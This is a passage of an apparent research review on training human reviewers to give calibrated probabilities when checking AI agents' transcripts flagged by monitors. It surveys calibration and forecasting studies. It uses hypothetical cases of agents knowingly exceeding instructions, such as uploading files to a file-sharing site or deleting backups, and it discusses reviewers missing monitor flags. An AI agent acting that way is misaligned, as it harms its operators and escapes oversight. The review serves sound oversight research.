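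Participants also got no calibration feedback. Nobody told them how often their solutions were right when they rated them 4, and three results were far too few for them to work it out. Keeping the same confidence may have been sensible, because someone who expects to check better next time has a reason not to lower it. Participants did check better, and their success rate on silent defects rose toward their confidence, so any gap between the two probably shrank.

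Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task that had failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, reviewers will rarely benefit from this extra care, because the last case they saw was nearly always harmless.

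Feedback after every judgment can produce much faster learning. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of colored dots, then an AI's answer about which color had the most dots, along with its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The colors were equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only clue to whether it was right. When the AI was overconfident, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants never really learned the pattern.

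This suggests that reviewers could learn how much to trust a monitor's score of 80 if they find out the outcomes of enough cases. The experiment is weaker evidence about reviewers' own probabilities, because participants gave yes-or-no answers. They also had advantages that reviewers rarely have, since half of the AI's answers were wrong and the feedback was immediate and certain.

### Other measurements of confidence

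Programmers judging smaller pieces of AI-written code were also about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 programmers on assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions but 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 in every case.

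If these programmers were reviewers, they would flag 49% of bad cases and 26% of harmless ones. An ROC curve drawn through that one point has an area of about 0.61, compared with 0.86 for Ana. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the exact accuracy may not apply to current models' work. Neither years of programming nor familiarity with AI tools predicted accuracy.

The study closest to transcript review is the final one in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). In it, 12 technology workers used a record of a web-browsing agent's steps and screenshots to check its answers, half of which were wrong. The researchers compared an ordinary display of the record with a new one that added a checklist of the task's requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions, and links to the relevant steps.

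Accuracy was about the same with both, at 73% and 77%. Confidence was not.

| Average confidence (1 to 7) | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the ordinary display, people were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the correct ones, so their confidence helped distinguish the two. The new display removed that difference. The researchers suspect that its green check marks contributed, since some appeared next to requirements that the agent had not met. The evidence is weak, with 12 participants and only about a dozen missed errors per display. It still suggests that confidence is not always useless, and that the way a company presents a case can make it useless.

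Incomplete explanations had a similar effect on the programmers. When a comment left out part of what an assertion did, their confidence averaged 4.25, compared with 3.99 when there was no comment, and they were less accurate than with a complete comment. Reviewers usually see a monitor's short explanation next to the transcript, so they face the same risk. It would be worth testing how that explanation changes the probabilities they report before relying on those probabilities.

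*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is unusual because it collected actual probabilities. In the larger experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each question three times: before reading GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time (in fact 75%).

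After doing their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in the group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The researchers think people took support for any part of the AI's argument as support for its conclusion. A reviewer who starts from an agent's plausible account of why it uploaded a file could make the same mistake, becoming more certain of the whole account with each detail they confirm.

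Still, the probabilities were not far off on average. In the first experiment, 192 people discussed similar questions with a chatbot that was right 75% of the time. The typical probability they gave to its answer rose from 53% before the discussion to 81% after. Measured in log-odds, they moved only about half as far toward its wrong answers as toward its right ones. So they had some ability to tell the two apart, but they were right on only 71% of the questions after the discussion, which is less than the AI alone. These were also factual questions on which the AI's error rate was known, and neither is true of suspected misbehavior.

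People's confidence in their checking may depend partly on how they feel about the tool. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed researchers who program with AI and found almost no correlation (0.05) between how many kinds of checks they reported and how confident they were in their checking. Confidence in checking was more strongly correlated with confidence in the tool (0.33) and with confidence in doing the task alone (0.30). The survey didn't measure whether anyone's checks worked, but its results are another reason not to assume that confident reviewers check carefully.

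No study from these two years appears to record people's confidence when they judge whether an AI is deceiving them. The closest is *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), in which people used an AI to detect lies. With an accurate detector, they reached an AUC of 0.76, while the detector alone reached 0.90. They wrongly dismissed accusations that the AI made with confidence. Anthropic's staff made a similar mistake when they dismissed correct flags as false positives. Reviewers may therefore trust an agent's explanation too much and a monitor's accusation too little, and both errors would make their suspicion probabilities too low.

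### Whether working with agents makes people worse at checking them

All of these studies were fairly short. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people get worse at oversight the longer they work with agents. Their first reason is that an agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than its user can read them, and that users who must approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve.

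Second, when the agent does the work, its user gets less practice at it and becomes less able to spot mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's approvals, and tired users tend to approve whatever sounds fluent and confident. Training could therefore favor confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would weaken scrutiny further.

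The evidence is best for the first step. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), an experiment on understanding code, found that AI help increased people's workload because they had to manage and check the AI's output as well as understand the code. The second step is harder to confirm. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on lost skills in other fields and a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which is about reviewing agents. Among the 36 programmers, those who often delegated work to agents were neither better nor worse at resolving silent defects than those who didn't, but one session with a small sample can't rule out a slow decline. The paper presents the feedback loop only as a hypothesis.

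The paper also answers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize actions while a long plan is running. This reply is weaker for reviewers who read transcripts afterwards and can take their time. There are also signs of adaptation. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of programmers' comments, reports that some said they now spend more time reviewing AI-written code than writing code. It proposes that skepticism makes reviews deeper and more effective, but slower. Other programmers complained that the amount of code had multiplied while the number of reviewers had not.

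The authors partly accept the objection that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations also demand attention and can bias whoever reads them. The checklist that made people more confident in wrong answers supports their point. They also recommend organizational measures, such as breaks, rotation between tasks, and keeping oversight away from anyone who benefits from approving the agent's work. A company with dedicated reviewers has already taken a step toward the last of these.

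One of their proposals is to have people record a judgment before seeing the AI's, so that its answer doesn't anchor theirs. This looks less promising on its own. When Recchia and colleagues had participants do this, the participants still became more confident in the AI's wrong answers. These participants knew little about the topics, though, and an expert's first judgment might hold up better.

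The last objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this, and that training on human approval can't be trusted to produce such AI if the people giving approval have stopped scrutinizing its work. They would accept this training as part of an oversight system only if companies audited the approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality. Scoring reviewers' suspicion probabilities against fully investigated cases could provide that measure.

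## What feedback training changes in laboratory experiments

Unlike the programmers in the previous section, participants in calibration experiments are shown how often their answers were right at each probability they stated. This feedback usually makes them less overconfident, often after a single session, but it doesn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most participants have been students or paid volunteers answering quiz questions, so the results are limited evidence about reviewers.

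### A training session step by step

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff ran the best-known feedback training experiment, reported in *Training for calibration* (1980). They put people through 11 sessions of 200 judgments each. Every question had two possible answers, as in "Is Rome or Tokyo farther from Melbourne?" Participants chose one and wrote down the probability that it was right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty.

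At the end of the session, the learner received a calibration curve for those 200 answers. If a learner gave 90% to 50 answers and got 38 right, the curve's point for 90% would be at 76%, well below the diagonal. According to Stone and Opel, the feedback also included the learner's Brier score and an overconfidence score, which is the average stated probability minus the share of correct answers. An experimenter discussed the feedback with the learner for five to ten minutes. In the next session, the learner answered another 200 questions, perhaps writing 75% where they would earlier have written 90%.

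The experimenters didn't tell learners the correct answer to any question, so the learners could improve their use of probabilities but not their geography.

Almost all the improvement from training came after the first round of feedback. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that among the 12 people who took the long course, calibration error fell from 0.015 to 0.005 and overconfidence fell from 6.3 percentage points to 2.0. A second experiment with a shorter course of only three sessions produced the same pattern. About a third of participants across both experiments seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before training, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff couldn't explain why.

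A company probably couldn't train reviewers this quickly, in a single afternoon, because 200 transcripts are much less informative than 200 quiz answers. These learners got about a third of their answers wrong, so each session gave them more than 60 errors to learn from. At the 2.4% base rate in Ana's example, 200 transcripts would contain about five bad cases.

### Outcomes, scores and warnings

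Outcome feedback concerns one judgment, for example that Tokyo was the wrong answer. Performance feedback covers the learner's whole record, for example that 76% of the answers they rated 90% were right. Benson and Önkal (1992) compared the two in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*. Participants made 55 forecasts of football games in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. One group learned only the outcomes. Other groups received information about their calibration, resolution, or the covariance between their forecasts and the outcomes.

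Calibration feedback improved calibration and reduced the forecasters' tendency to give probabilities that were too high. All of the improvement came between the second and third sessions, so participants received feedback twice before it helped, whereas Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's learners needed it only once. A calibration curve based on 55 forecasts is much rougher than one based on 200 answers, which may explain the delay.

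Outcome feedback alone had very little effect. Feedback about resolution had only slightly more, probably because someone who learns that their forecasts don't separate wins from losses still doesn't know what to look for in a team.

In other experiments, outcome feedback has helped. In *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (1995), calibration improved in every group, including the one that received only simple outcome feedback. Stone and Opel suggest that outcome feedback helps when it shows people accurately how well they are doing overall. They describe a 1987 experiment in which Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. People who saw the answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while those who didn't stayed overconfident. In a 1997 study by Stankov and Crawford, by contrast, people who saw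 their results on a vocabulary test became more overconfident, presumably because they thought they were doing well.

This should concern companies that tell reviewers the results of investigations one case at a time. Most of those results will be "harmless", and a reviewer would have to keep a tally to discover, for example, that only 30% of the cases they rated 60% likely to be bad were bad. The company could keep the tally and show reviewers the totals.

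General advice about overconfidence can't replace showing people their own record. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report of a research program that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff worked on from 1980 to 1983, found that warning people about overconfidence didn't reduce it. Long instructions explaining how the researchers would measure calibration had no effect either. A company that only tells reviewers that people are often overconfident should expect little change.

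### Teaching the subject

Reviewers also need to learn how to read transcripts, and an experiment on art history suggests that this requires separate training. Stone and Opel showed 84 students who knew little about art 100 slides of artworks, half easy and half hard. Each slide came with two possible periods, and the students gave the probability that the work came from the later one. After training, they rated another 100 slides.

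One group received calibration feedback. An experimenter spent two to five minutes with each student, explaining their calibration curve and advising them to avoid extreme probabilities where appropriate. The student then had to summarize the advice and could keep the curve for the second test. A second group got a half-hour lesson on the features of each period, with a handout and practice on 20 slides. A third group did an unrelated task.

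The table shows averages before and after training, with overconfidence in percentage points.

| Training | Overconfidence, hard slides | Overconfidence, easy slides | Resolution, hard slides | Resolution, easy slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.106 → 0.116 |
| Art history lesson | 17.6 → 18.4 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.109 → 0.141 |
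| Neither | 18.8 → 16.8 | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence without improving discrimination. The lesson had the opposite effect on the hard slides, where students' accuracy rose from 57% to 71%. On the easy slides, their accuracy rose from 74% to 81%, but their confidence rose more, which left them more overconfident than before.

The untrained group also improved on the easy slides, so the lesson's advantage over that group in discrimination is clear only on the hard ones. Calibration feedback's advantage over the untrained group in reducing overconfidence is also clear only on the hard slides, and just barely. Still, the main conclusion agrees with earlier work, in which neither Lichtenstein and Fischhoff nor Benson and Önkal found that calibration feedback improved discrimination. Sharp, Cutler and Penrod did find an improvement in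 1988, but Stone and Opel argue that it was probably an artifact, because people who spread their answers over more probabilities can get a higher resolution score without knowing any more.

All 84 students, including the untrained group, heard a short explanation of calibration with example curves before they began. The three most accurate could each win $20. The students were still overconfident by about 18 points on the hard slides.

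For reviewers, the equivalent of the art lesson is a course on how agents work, what permissions they usually have, and which details distinguish a mistake from a deliberate violation. Such a course could help Ben tell cases apart, whereas Carl needs to see his calibration curve. Most new reviewers will probably need both kinds of training.

A company that offers only the course on agents could make its reviewers both more accurate and more overconfident. Stone and Opel think the art students' confidence was reasonable, because the students knew they had learned something but couldn't tell how much, and the handout presented each period's features almost as fixed rules. In an earlier experiment, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff taught people to distinguish European from American handwriting by letting them study samples and work out their own rules. They got 71% right and were less overconfident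 than an untrained group, which got 51% right. This suggests that reviewers should study real transcripts instead of memorizing a list of warning signs, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

Stone and Opel recommend giving people both kinds of training but didn't test them together. It would make sense to give reviewers calibration feedback after the course on agents, or at least to repeat it then, because a calibration curve drawn before the course shows how they judged when they knew less.

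### New numbers or better judgment

People could become better calibrated by changing only the numbers they write. Someone who learns that their 90% answers are right 76% of the time can write 76% whenever they feel that sure. People could also learn to weigh the evidence more carefully, so that they feel sure less often when they are wrong. This would be more useful to a company, since software can change the numbers without training anyone.

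The speed of the learning supports the first explanation. Koriat and colleagues thought that when nearly all of the improvement comes after one round of feedback, people have probably learned to make simple adjustments. Consistent with this, the art students who received calibration feedback rarely used 0% or 100% afterwards, and most of their answers were between 30% and 70%. In the other two groups, 0% and 100% were the most common answers and generally the worst calibrated.

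In a follow-up study, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 500 two-choice questions to 12 untrained people, 15 people who had taken their training course between three months and a year earlier, and eight researchers, including themselves, who had studied other people's calibration.

| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence (percentage points) | 5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
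| Calibration error | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Share of answers rated 100% | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

All eight experts were underconfident. They knew that people tend to be overconfident and had corrected for it too much. As a group, they were no better calibrated than people who had never heard of the problem. The trained group did best, which suggests the benefits of training can last for months, although its members were volunteers who had agreed to return.

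The last row of the table shows sensitivity, which is the difference in people's confidence between easy and hard questions divided by the difference in their accuracy. Across all three groups, people got 81% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones right, a gap of about 24 points. Someone with a perfect sensitivity of 1 would therefore be about 24 points more confident on the easy questions. A sensitivity of 0.30 means confidence rose less than a third as much as accuracy. The trained group was no more sensitive than the untrained one, so its members had apparently learned to lower their confidence overall without learning to recognize which questions deserved less of it.

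This also casts doubt on the trained group's success. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that untrained people would be neither over- nor underconfident on a test where they got 78% right, the trained group at 63% and the experts at 58%. The trained group got 67% right on this test, the same as in the last round of its training. They may have been well calibrated only because the test's difficulty happened to be close to that level. A reviewer who trains on a set where half the cases are bad could likewise learn probabilities that suit that set but are far too high for the real queue.

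The experts were clearly more sensitive than both other groups, but nobody knows whether they had learned this from their research or had always been better at it. Perceptronics later described the same experts as no more sensitive than untrained people, which contradicts the original figures. It called their lower confidence a "technical correction" and argued that greater sensitivity would require changes in how people think.

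Changing how people think about their answers may also help. Koriat and colleagues asked people to write down every reason they could find for and against each answer before giving a probability. Overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8 without feedback, roughly the same improvement as from the training course. In a second experiment, people wrote only one or two reasons. Writing a reason against their answer significantly improved their calibration, while writing a supporting reason made no difference. This suggests that people normally think of supporting reasons unprompted and neglect opposing ones.

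The effect may not be reliable. People who wrote one reason on each side didn't improve significantly, and Perceptronics mentions a later experiment in which giving reasons for and against didn't help. People also found the task hard. Eleven of the 66 asked for a reason against their answer wrote mostly reasons for it, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

Performance feedback therefore seems mainly to change the numbers people use, and searching for contrary evidence may improve the judgment behind them. Training could combine the two. Before assigning 60% to the upload to the file-sharing site, a reviewer could write down the best innocent explanation. Before closing the deletion of the backups at 3%, they could write down the best sign that the agent knew it was breaking a rule. This takes time, so it would be better suited to the few cases that reach a person than to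 a first pass through many.

### From quiz questions to transcripts

The people Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained improved modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. Koriat and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that people learn only to adjust the numbers they report, because such an adjustment should work on any topic that uses the same scale.

Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, tested whether calibration training transfers to a professional subject. They asked 54 petroleum engineering students and recent graduates for ranges that they were 80% sure contained the right number. Before one group received feedback, its ranges contained the answer to general knowledge questions only 42% of the time. After the feedback, its ranges contained the answer about 60% of the time on new general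 knowledge questions, but only about 50% of the time on petroleum engineering questions.

About half of the trained group's improvement over its own starting point carried over to the engineering questions, but an untrained group did just as well on those questions, so that comparison shows no carryover. The sample was too small to show whether the training carried over, and the researchers had moved two people who failed a quiz on the feedback into the untrained group. The participants may not have realized that the lesson applied to their own subject, and a reminder might have helped. More than half of them had already taken a course that taught calibration, but they started out no better calibrated than the others.

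Training can carry over to real forecasts under better conditions. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts of American college football games over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of training with the more challenging version modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and accuracy. However, football forecasters soon learn who won, and upsets are far more common than misbehavior in a typical stream of transcripts.

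A company would be safest training reviewers on transcripts, with the same definition of misbehavior and the same form they will use at work. It would also have to change the scale used in most of these experiments, because rating confidence in a chosen answer from 50 to 100% can hide the error that matters most to a reviewer.

Carl, whose ratings implied three times as many bad cases as there were, shows how. If we convert his ratings to confidence in a yes-or-no answer, he is 60% confident that 40 transcripts are bad, 80% confident that 160 are harmless, and 98% confident that 800 are harmless. He is right about 12, 152 and 796 of them, respectively. His average confidence is 93.6% and his overall accuracy is 96%, so he is slightly underconfident on the half-range scale. A trainer who looked only at those two averages would tell him to be more confident. He might then raise his 60% ratings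 to 70%, although only 30% of those transcripts are bad.

The half-range scale can also hide discrimination. Stone and Opel describe a doctor who gives some babies a 75% chance of being male and others 25%. If the doctor is well calibrated, these forecasts are useful, but on the half-range scale the doctor is 75% confident every time and appears to have no discrimination. Stone and Opel avoided both problems by asking for the probability of one fixed event on a scale from 0 to 100%, which is also how a suspicion probability works.

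Even their scale was too coarse for rare misbehavior. It went up in steps of 10 points, so students had no option between 0% and 10%. In the follow-up with experts, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff grouped together all answers from 90% to 99%. A reviewer who is 90% to 99% sure that a case is harmless is giving a 1% to 10% probability of misbehavior, and all of those answers would fall into that one group. These experiments therefore can't show whether feedback teaches people to distinguish a 1% case from a 5% one.

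Feedback may make people less precise. Benson and Önkal found that forecasters who received performance feedback switched from two-digit probabilities, such as 0.35, to one-digit ones, such as 0.4. Those who received calibration or resolution feedback also used fewer different values. Coarser probabilities do little harm in football forecasts, but a reviewer who rounded to the nearest 10% would give 0% to every case below 5%.

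*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows mathematically that people who know every previous outcome when they make each judgment should always expect to be calibrated. Without those outcomes, they should expect it only if they regard the cases as independent. Reviewers may meet neither condition, because they rarely learn what happened in the cases they close, and one faulty instruction can cause the same misbehavior in many transcripts. The paper suggests that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced." The experiments show that training can work, but reviewers would need regular results from closed cases to know whether it was still working.

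Of everything in this training, the advice to avoid extreme probabilities transfers worst to transcript review. It helped the art students because both answers were common and the students were often wrong when they were certain. Most transcripts in a review queue are harmless, and many should get a probability close to zero. If Ana followed the advice and raised her 800 ratings of 0.5% to 5%, her ratings would add up to 60 expected bad cases instead of 24. A company that escalated everything she rated at 5% or more would then have to investigate all 1,000 transcripts instead of 200.

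## Calibration training for analysts, officials and forecasters

Calibration training has made national security officials and intelligence analysts less certain of their judgments. This improved their probabilities where they had been overconfident but worsened them elsewhere. Training also clearly improved discrimination in one setting, a series of forecasting tournaments in which participants often had months to work on a question and eventually learned the answer.

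### What officials were sure of

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, all attending defense colleges. Each participant read 30 to 40 statements, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defense than all other countries combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. Most answered on a scale from 0 to 100%, like the one for a suspicion probability. Nearly all the statements concerned present facts, so Friedman could score the answers immediately.

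| Officials' stated chance | Share of statements that were true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |

When officials answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than the 0.250 they would have gotten by answering 50% every time. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they did know something about the subjects, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better by making every answer less extreme.

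The officials were overconfident even when they didn't have to use unfamiliar numbers. A random subset answered in the words that US intelligence agencies use to express probability, and 32% of the statements they considered "almost certain" were false.

These were quick answers without research, so they reflect first impressions. They are a reasonable guide to how reviewers with only a few minutes per transcript will answer, but the error rate for answers given with certainty doesn't apply to those reviewers. In Ana's queue, where 2.4% of cases were bad, someone who answered 0% to every case without reading it would be wrong only 2.4% of the time, so a company can't treat a low error rate among a reviewer's certain answers as a sign of skill.

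### Agreeing with the question

Officials also tended to give too high a probability to whichever statement they were asked about. For 280 questions, Friedman wrote two opposite versions and gave each official one of them at random. For example, some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110%, and the total was above 100% for 244 of the 280 questions.

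Friedman suggests two possible reasons. People may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or they may tend to agree with what they are asked to consider.

Suppose reviewers have the same tendency, and their form asks for the chance that the agent knowingly went beyond its instructions. An excess of 10 points across two opposite questions is about 5 points for each. If all of Ana's ratings rose by 5 points, her 1,000 transcripts would imply 74 bad cases instead of 24. This is probably too pessimistic, because a tendency that moves a rating from 50% to 55% should move a rating of 0.5% much less. Going from 50% to 55% multiplies the odds by about 1.2, and doing the same to each of Ana's ratings would raise her total only to about 28. Only a test on transcripts could show which figure is closer.

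The tendency could also make reviewers less suspicious if they have an innocent explanation in mind. A monitor's flag suggests misbehavior, but an agent's written reasoning often suggests an innocent explanation, and a form could just as easily have reviewers judge whether the case is harmless. In Recchia and colleagues' experiments, participants became more confident in an AI's wrong answers after researching them, perhaps because they tended to agree with the answer they were shown.

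A company could easily measure this by copying Friedman's design. For the same transcripts, half of its reviewers would give the chance that the agent knowingly went beyond its instructions, and the other half would give the chance that it did not. If the two averages add up to more than 100%, the wording is affecting the answers.

Friedman's remedy is to consider several possibilities at once. In 2002, US analysts judged that Iraq was importing aluminum tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. It might have helped to ask the analysts what the tubes were for, with both uses listed. A reviewer's form could similarly ask for separate probabilities that the agent knowingly broke a rule, made a mistake or had permission, and require them to add up to 100%. But the list could introduce its own bias, because a reviewer who starts by giving each explanation a one-third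 probability would be far too suspicious of most transcripts.

### Two minutes of training

Friedman randomly chose 689 officials to read a briefing before the survey, while 643 others went straight to the questions. The briefing explained that earlier officials had been overconfident, showed their calibration curve, and said that almost all of them would have scored better with less certainty. Officials spent an average of two minutes reading it.

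People who had read the briefing had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who hadn't. Their answers were also closer to 50%, averaging 23 percentage points away instead of 28. Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to this extra caution.

The result conflicts with Perceptronics' finding that warning people about overconfidence doesn't reduce it. One difference is that the officials saw how people in their own profession had performed, which may be harder to dismiss than a general warning. A company could similarly show new reviewers their team's calibration curve.

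Still, even the officials who read the briefing would have done better by answering 50% every time. They took the survey right after reading the briefing, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted a week. Friedman's advice to treat an unlikely statement as closer to 40% than to 10% would also mislead reviewers, for the same reason as the advice the art students received to avoid extreme probabilities.

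### A course that increased underconfidence

*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) tested a much longer program. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts took a commercial online course that lasts three to four hours and includes six practice tests with feedback.

The course teaches analysts a routine for checking their confidence. An analyst who feels 80% sure of an answer imagines two bets. One pays $1,000 if the answer is right, and the other pays $1,000 on the spin of a wheel that wins 80% of the time. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 80% sure, and lowers both the estimate and the wheel's odds until the two bets seem equally good. The analyst then assumes that the answer is wrong, thinks of reasons why, and adjusts the estimate again.

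Kelly and Mandel tested the analysts about a week before the course and again afterwards, usually within a day or two. Each test had two parts, both about city populations. In one, analysts judged 20 statements true or false and gave their confidence from 50 to 100%. In the other, they gave 20 ranges, each of which they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

The analysts' ranges were much too narrow at first. The course reduced overconfidence on them by 1.17 standard deviations and calibration error by 1.05, both large effects. But the analysts were initially underconfident on the true-or-false statements, and the course increased their underconfidence by 0.37 standard deviations. Their calibration error on these statements also rose, though the increase could have been due to chance.

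Analysts who improved more on one part did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered people's confidence without making them better at sensing when they were right. This isn't surprising, since the course included several reminders that most people are overconfident and little about underconfidence. The study had no untrained group, so taking a second test may account for some of the change.

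Whether people are overconfident or underconfident evidently depends on the task as well as the people. Friedman's officials were overconfident on the survey, while the working analysts' forecasts that Mandel and Barnes collected were underconfident. Friedman suggests that an organization's procedures may overcorrect its analysts' natural overconfidence. Difficulty probably matters too. People tend to be most overconfident on hard questions, and Kelly and Mandel's analysts got about 78% of the true-or-false statements right.

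Before buying a course, a company should therefore test which way its reviewers err on transcripts. A general knowledge quiz wouldn't be enough, because the same analysts erred in opposite directions on two kinds of question about the same subject.

### The forecasting tournaments

The best evidence that the effects of training can last comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed from 2011 to 2015 in forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test by a certain date, and could update them until the question closed. The team randomly assigned some of the volunteers to training.

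Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, describe the training, which never took more than an hour. It covered overconfidence and other common biases, and the difference between calibration and resolution. It also taught forecasters how to approach a question:

- Find a comparison class, a group of similar past cases, and see how often the event happened in it.
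- Look for existing statistical models, and average independent estimates.
- Update the forecast as evidence comes in, by an amount that fits its strength.
- Review past forecasts to see what went wrong.

Later versions added advice on politics, such as considering who holds power and what they want.

Chang and colleagues return to Iraq to show how a comparison class can help. At the time of the 2003 invasion, about 4% of countries had or were suspected of having nuclear weapons, and about 17% of countries in the Middle East had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These figures should have made analysts hesitate to treat Iraqi weapons as nearly certain, though they couldn't settle the question. The researchers found no record that anyone had considered such figures.

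Trained forecasters had better Brier scores in all four years, by 6 to 12%. In the second year, when the gain was largest, they averaged 0.34, compared with 0.39 for untrained forecasters. These scores use Brier's original scale, so they need to be halved before comparing them with Friedman's. The analysis left out people who made forecasts on 30 or fewer questions in a year, so its results apply to persistent forecasters.

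Comparison classes may have been the most useful part of the training. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which principles they had used for a forecast, and the forecasts that cited comparison classes were the most accurate. Citing the political advice was not associated with greater accuracy. But forecasters chose when to cite each principle, and comparison classes may be easier to find for easier questions. Forecasts that cited a review of past mistakes were among the least accurate, probably because people conduct such reviews after getting something wrong.

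Forecasters who returned for another year were not significantly more accurate than new ones, although those who updated their forecasts more often on each question did better. A company's longest-serving reviewers may therefore not give the best probabilities.

### Confidence, teams and discrimination

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examined 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made in the competition's first three years. It compared the probability each forecaster gave to the outcome they thought most likely with how often such outcomes happened.

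| Forecasters | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In teams, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In teams, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Overall overconfidence was about 3 points, compared with an average of 9 in earlier research. Training cut it by about half, mostly by lowering confidence. Combining training with teamwork reduced it to about 1 point.

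The teams had around 15 members, who exchanged evidence and criticism online. Teamwork mainly made people more accurate. Moore and colleagues suspect that teamwork helped because the members were strangers whose only goal was accuracy. Reviewers who share an office have to get along, so they may be slower to challenge one another and may benefit less from teamwork.

Even these forecasters were overconfident when they claimed complete certainty. Events they rated 100% likely happened 84% of the time, less often than events they rated 95% likely, which happened 90% of the time. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) found that forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time when people made them early in the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time near the end. A reviewer who closes a case at 0%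 after one reading is like the early forecaster, but doesn't have months to reconsider.

Mellers and colleagues also found that training improved both calibration and resolution in each of the first two years, though the evidence was much stronger for resolution. In the laboratory, by contrast, calibration feedback reduced overconfidence but didn't help people tell cases apart.

The content of the training probably explains the difference. Forecasters learned how to find and weigh evidence as well as how to use probabilities, and they received scores throughout the year. Stone and Opel recommended a similar combination of subject teaching and calibration feedback. The gains remained after the researchers controlled for how late people forecast and how often they updated, so these factors don't fully explain them.

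The result of a single question can be misleading. In September 2011, forecasters estimated the chance that a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, which was about how often such events happened, and lowered their estimates as the months passed without one. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. On the scale from 0 to 2, trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

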